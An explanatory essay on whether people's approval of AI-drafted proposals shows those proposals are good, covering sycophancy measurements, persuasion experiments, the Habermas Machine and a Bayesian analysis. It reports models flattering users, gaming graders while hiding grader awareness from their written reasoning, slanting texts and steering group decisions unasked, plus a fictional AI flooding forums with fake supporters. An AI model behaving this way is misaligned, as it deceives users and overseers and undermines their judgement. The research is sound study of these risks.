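The problem persists in later measurements. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported results for 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to induce agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. An earlier conversation also raised it, even one with a different invented user, while long analytical text slightly lowered it. A campaign that gives its chatbot a file on each voter could therefore get a more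 agreeable chatbot instead of a more persuasive one, although the tested models were not instructed to persuade.

Meta's researchers recommend collecting judgements from a more representative group and rebalancing the data so that it doesn't reward agreement where a correction is needed. The small preference for agreement in Community Alignment suggests this could help. Yang and colleagues argue that developers must also clean up the earlier training data, since a model that is already sycophantic when preference training begins will often stay that way.

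Training that reduces one kind of sycophancy may not reduce another. In SmolLM3, the smallest of the open models, the training stages after imitation lowered the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer from 53% to 43%. But it still took the user's side on matters of opinion about 92% of the time, almost exactly as often as before. The second result is more worrying for political conversations.

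Reward-seeking is even harder to fix, because a model that does whatever the grader rewards will also do well on tests of good behaviour. A developer who checks only the model's answers could easily conclude that the problem was solved. Højmark and colleagues give a hand-picked example in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote code in the style the user preferred. They also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness that did not appear in its written reasoning.

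## If an AI drafts a proposal, what does people's approval show?

When people approve of an AI-drafted proposal now, for example by voting for it or rating it highly, their approval is some evidence that the proposal is good. A good proposal here is one that has people's reflective endorsement, meaning that they would still support it after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Approval becomes weaker evidence of this as the AI gets better at winning approval for bad proposals too.

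### Designs in which an AI drafts and people decide

The idea of using human approval to check an AI's plans is more than twenty years old. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very capable AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on that. As one check, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could veto it but not change it.

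Language models made such designs more concrete. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Leike (2023) notes that chatbots already face questions about values, such as what to tell someone who asks about abortion, and may later help decide which drugs to approve. He suggests training a model on the deliberations of representative groups of people so that it can work out what such a group would conclude about a new question. *Democratic AI constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, a forum post, proposes that a model debate and merge draft constitutions in pairs until one is left.

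An AI constitution is a document describing the values and behaviour that developers want their AI to have. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* calls for one to guide artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people, and suggests using current models to improve the drafts. It includes a draft by DeepSeek's r1 model, so an AI is in effect proposing its successors' values.

Developers have not asked people to ratify an AI's constitution, which would mean accepting or rejecting a finished text. Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution for Anthropic's Claude, says in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* that publishing it lets people see what the company intends and respond with feedback.

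In ordinary politics, an AI that drafts a proposal may also run the campaign for it. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026), the political scientist David Altman describes a fictional European country in 2029 where an AI drafts a citizens' initiative on mass deportation, organizes the collection of signatures and floods online forums with invented supporters. The measure passes with 58% of the vote. Altman asks whether that result would be a triumph of direct democracy or its failure.

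### Four premises

The case for distrusting such a result rests on four premises:

1. The drafter can predict what people will approve.
2. It can search many drafts for the one with the highest predicted approval.
3. Approval depends on more than merit.
4. Training or selection rewards the drafter for approval.

If all four are true, some drafts will win because they are good and others because they are appealing, and the vote alone can't show which.

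Prediction works best when developers have data from people doing the same task. GPT-4 predicted effects well across very different experiments, but this showed little about its ability to rank similar drafts. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that writes statements for small groups, uses a small model trained on people's own rankings of statements. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that this model predicted rankings more accurately than a much larger general-purpose model, and that predicting and counting each member's vote did more to win endorsement than any other part of the system.

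Searching many drafts takes little effort, but its measured benefits are modest. In the *Science* experiments, choosing among candidate replies made open models clearly more persuasive but did little for commercial ones. Searching also improves the proposals if people reward merit. Suppose approval is the sum of a draft's merit and its appeal, which are unrelated. Half of the extra approval from searching then comes from better merit if drafts vary equally in both, but only one fifth does if the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of merit.

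The evidence is strongest for the premise that approval depends on more than merit. When researchers assigned models a side to argue, the models shifted people's views toward that side, whichever it was. GPT-4o, for example, was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. Since a theory can't be both true and false, one of those shifts must have been away from the truth.

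People can also like a process for a benefit it doesn't provide. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to divide real money, $7,200 in total, among charities. In the larger of the two experiments, with 675 people, Google's Gemini facilitated two of each group's three discussions. Participants preferred the discussions with a facilitator, often because those discussions felt more inclusive. But Gemini didn't significantly increase agreement, and messages were spread about as unevenly among participants as they were without it.

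Gemini also changed where the money went, although nobody had asked it to favour any charity. The Global Fund for Women's share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points (pp) lower with one version of the facilitator and 3.8 pp lower with the other. The transcripts suggest that Gemini gave participants' more unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them. Parisi and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and most groups already agreed so closely that a facilitator could do little to help. The experiment still shows that people can prefer a process that steers their decision.

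Developers decide whether to reward the drafting model for winning approval. Chat models get some of their training from such rewards, and a campaign that runs an optimization loop rewards approval on purpose. Selection can have the same effect as training. If officials send every rejected draft back to be rewritten, only text that wins approval remains, whatever the model was trained for.

A drafter can also slant a text without any such reward. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that models from several developers systematically pushed texts on a wide range of contested topics in one direction when drafting or improving them.

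Applying any of this to values is a guess, because the persuasion experiments covered policies, candidates, conspiracy theories and charitable gifts, and none asked participants to approve a set of principles for an AI. Values could be harder to shift, as views of Trump and Harris were, or easier, because few people have a settled opinion on what a superintelligence should do and models had larger effects on unfamiliar questions.

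People can also easily approve broad principles without noticing what they imply. Under the r1 draft, superintelligent systems are to care for everything that can feel and favour no species or physical form. Many people might vote for that because it sounds kind, without realizing that it gives humans no priority over animals or machines. Some would still support it once they understood this, but the vote wouldn't show how many.

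### How much a yes vote is worth

Suppose an AI drafts 100 good proposals and 100 bad ones. With ordinary wording, voters approve 80 of the good ones and 30 of the bad ones, so an approved proposal has an 80/110, or 73%, chance of being good. If optimized wording raises those numbers to 90 and 70, the chance falls to 90/160, or 56%. That is only slightly above the 50% chance before the vote, even though more good proposals pass.

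Bayes' rule gives the general result:

odds that an approved proposal is good = odds before the vote × (approval rate of good proposals / approval rate of bad proposals)

The ratio in brackets is 2.7 with ordinary wording and 1.3 with optimized wording, so a drafter can make approval less informative without making good proposals less popular.

Optimized wording weakens rejection as evidence less than it weakens approval. With ordinary wording, 22% of rejected proposals are good, and with optimized wording, 25% are. But voters stop only 30 of the 100 bad proposals, down from 70. Likewise, a Last Judge's veto would still be a good sign that something was wrong, but the lack of a veto would be much less reassuring.

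These approval rates are invented, but a jump from 30% to 70% takes a smaller change in votes than one might expect. Suppose a majority decides, and support averages 58% for good proposals and 45% for bad ones, with a standard deviation of 9.5 percentage points between proposals in each group. Those figures produce the original approval rates of 80% and 30%. The table shows what happens if persuasive wording adds the same amount of support to every proposal.

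| Support added by wording, pp | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass | Chance that an approved proposal is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| 3 | 88% | 42% | 68% |
| 5 | 91% | 50% | 65% |
| 10 | 97% | 70% | 58% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 94% | 51% |

Ten points is within the range that models have achieved in conversation, but the people they persuaded had just talked to the model and had heard no opposing campaign. A written proposal that people read once would probably be nearer the top of the table.

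Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If officials can reword and resubmit a rejected proposal, for up to three votes in total, and the votes are independent, 66% of bad proposals and 99% of good ones eventually pass. An approved proposal then has a 60% chance of being good, even without optimization. Real votes on the same proposal wouldn't be independent, so the true effect would be smaller.

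Approval can also be weak evidence when a proposal is already very likely to be good. If nine in ten of the AI's proposals are good, a vote approving one with optimized wording raises the chance that it is good only from 90% to 92%. Nearly all of that confidence comes from already knowing that the drafter is reliable, and many of these designs include a vote because people don't know that.

### The Habermas Machine

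The Habermas Machine is the best evidence on the other side, because it satisfies most of the premises and still seems to produce approval worth having. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the UK in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

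Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to each other directly. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, and a language model turned the opinions into 16 candidate group statements. A reward model then predicted how each member would rank the candidates. The system combined the predicted rankings as if counting a ranked-choice election and kept the winner. It repeated this to give the group several statements, which the members rated and ranked themselves. They then criticized the top-ranked statement in writing, and the system produced revised versions for another vote.

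The researchers compared the system with people by randomly making one member of each of 75 six-person groups a mediator. Mediators had training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but the researchers adjusted for length and found that it didn't fully explain why people endorsed them more strongly. The mediators weren't professionals, and the comparison left out the round of criticism.

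Participants preferred the statement revised in response to their criticisms to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have done so just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had another 245 people rank a set of statements that included revisions made without their criticisms. People ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

The groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of members on the larger and smaller sides of an issue grew by about 8 percentage points on average. In one set of groups, unanimity rose from 23% to 39% of discussions. The gap did not change among 372 people who only read and rated each other's opinions, so seeing other views wasn't enough to reduce division. It grew similarly when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that mediation mattered more than the AI.

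The system didn't ignore minorities, even though it maximizes approval. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average. In an analysis of the texts, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticisms seem to have increased the minority's influence. Opinion still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The results held up in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Some opinions shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. A slant in the AI's statements could have caused such shifts. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of a group's statements and the direction its members'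 opinions moved (p = 0.15), but the test covered only about 125 discussions and could have missed a modest effect.

### Why a group statement is easier to judge

Tessler told a reporter that the model "was not trained to be persuasive but to act as a mediator," according to Equality by Lot's *Nobel prize winning AI technology creates the “Habermas machine”* (2024). Mediation does differ from persuasion here, since the system had no position to win people over to, but its developers trained it to maximize endorsement.

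More importantly, people were judging a different kind of thing. A group statement is good largely because the members recognize their views in it, and they know those views better than anyone, so their approval is close to what it is supposed to measure. The quality of a policy or an AI constitution depends partly on its consequences, which voters can't see when they read it. The Habermas Machine shows that optimizing for approval can work well when people can check the result themselves, but not what happens when they can't.

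Even for group statements, endorsement isn't the same as quality. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority view than the human mediators', but found no difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarized the opinions or whether they included the minority view.

Some critics think the goal itself is wrong. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes two of them. Volpe argues that Habermas did not want discussion steered towards consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that choosing what to optimize already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. The paper concludes that participants must also be able to trace and contest how the system represents them. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion. Tessler and colleagues reply that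 people can endorse a statement that fairly records their disagreement, so approval doesn't require everyone to think alike.

Other objections concern how well informed the approval is. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the system gives participants no information about the issue. The citizens' assembly also heard no expert testimony, so its members may have moved closer together without becoming better informed. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine predicts how much each person would like each candidate statement instead of asking them. People rank the finalists, but they never see the drafts that the predictions eliminated.

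Minorities may also need stronger protection than a high average approval rating provides. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) examines whether a voting rule can guarantee minorities influence in every group, and whether 16 drafts are enough to include a statement that is common ground.

Checking an AI's draft against people's opinions gets harder as groups grow. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that optimizing for endorsement among thousands of people could produce bland statements with little content, and that nobody could easily tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included invented ones. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results ten at a time. Residents could inspect the statement at each level.

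*Habermolt* (2026) addresses a different limit, the time people need to read and respond, by having AI representatives deliberate for them. This could include many more people, but it replaces some of their approval with predicted approval. If the representatives and the drafter misunderstand people in the same way, the discussion includes no people who could notice the error.

### Persuasion that helps people judge

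An AI that wins votes for its proposals can also make those votes more informative. Suppose it explains its proposals so clearly that voters approve 95% of the good ones and only 20% of the bad ones. An approved proposal then has an 83% chance of being good, up from 73%. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that powerful AI persuasion could do good under the right conditions. Their evidence that models persuade partly through factual claims gives some reason for hope.

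Rational persuasion gives people relevant reasons they can assess. Manipulation bypasses their judgement, for instance by inventing evidence, hiding a relevant fact or applying pressure. One test is whether people would still accept the influence if they saw how it worked. Another is whether the technique works equally well for a bad proposal. If it does, approval is less informative, even if every sentence is true.

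The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that honesty helps with the second test. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting the theories, most of which were false, but hardly affected how well it debunked them.

Much of what models do in conversation is hard to classify as legitimate or illegitimate persuasion. The AI made dozens of factual claims in its contests against expert humans, and each may be a legitimate reason to change one's mind. But nobody can check that many claims during a short conversation, and a person who gives in to their number hasn't assessed the argument. A written proposal is easier to assess because voters can read it at their own pace and show it to someone who disagrees.

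### Making approval worth more

Organizers could measure how much of a proposal's support comes from its wording by having someone with no stake in the result write a plain version of the same proposal. They would show each version to a random half of a sample without naming the writer. If 60% support the AI's version and 50% support the plain one, the AI's wording adds about 10 percentage points. Requiring 60% of the vote instead of 50% would restore the original 73% in the example, if the wording helps all proposals equally.

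A more direct test would have the same AI write some proposals that independent experts judge to be bad, and mix them with its real ones. The share of the bad proposals that a trial sample approves estimates how often bad proposals pass, the figure that matters most in the Bayesian example. The test works better for policies than for values, where experts may not agree on what is bad. Organizers would have to keep the AI from recognizing the test, and tell participants about it afterwards.

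Approval is better evidence that a proposal is good if people vote again after a delay, because persuasion fades. If an initial boost of 10 percentage points fades at the same rate as the opinion shifts in the conversation experiments, a second vote after a month raises the chance that an approved proposal is good from 58% to 66%, and waiting ten months raises it to 70%. But people may forget good reasons as well as bad ones, and a drafter that can keep talking to them may renew its influence.

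Letting voters choose between drafts from rival AIs could help them more than asking them to vote yes or no on one draft. If two AIs are equally good at winning approval, that skill partly cancels out and the choice depends more on the drafts' merit. The AIs could also criticize each other's drafts. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries, and they think debate between models is promising but unproven.

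Competition between AI drafters helps less if they are wrong about the same things, as models often are when predicting public opinion. Voters may also end up choosing between two appealing proposals that serve the drafters' owners. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides of a contest need the most capable systems, the companies that control those systems gain leverage.

Independent fact-checkers can catch invented evidence and ask what a proposal would do in practice, but they are less useful for judging values. *Time to think about ASI constitutions* points out that breaking a constitution into small questions for people to judge may end in questions of preference that facts can't settle. The same post recommends short documents because they are easier to evaluate, although a short principle can also leave more of its consequences unstated.

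Altman's suggestions include watermarks on AI-generated content, AI platforms run in the public interest and independent audits of the algorithms. Auditors could examine what a drafter's training rewarded, which readers can't see. Labels alone probably won't do much, since people in the Habermas Machine experiments knew an algorithm had written the statements.

People could also contribute before there is a draft to approve. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), about 1,000 people suggested principles for Anthropic's "collective constitution" on the online platform Polis, and researchers reduced the suggestions to 75 principles. About half of the public's version overlapped with the company's own constitution. A model trained on it performed equally well on general tests and showed less bias. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) argues that this kind of popular authorship can give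 an AI democratic legitimacy.

Principles that people propose themselves are better evidence of what they want than their approval of someone else's text, because no drafter has chosen the options for them. But somebody still has to turn thousands of suggestions into a document. If an AI does that and learns which versions people like, its wording could again win more support than the principles deserve.
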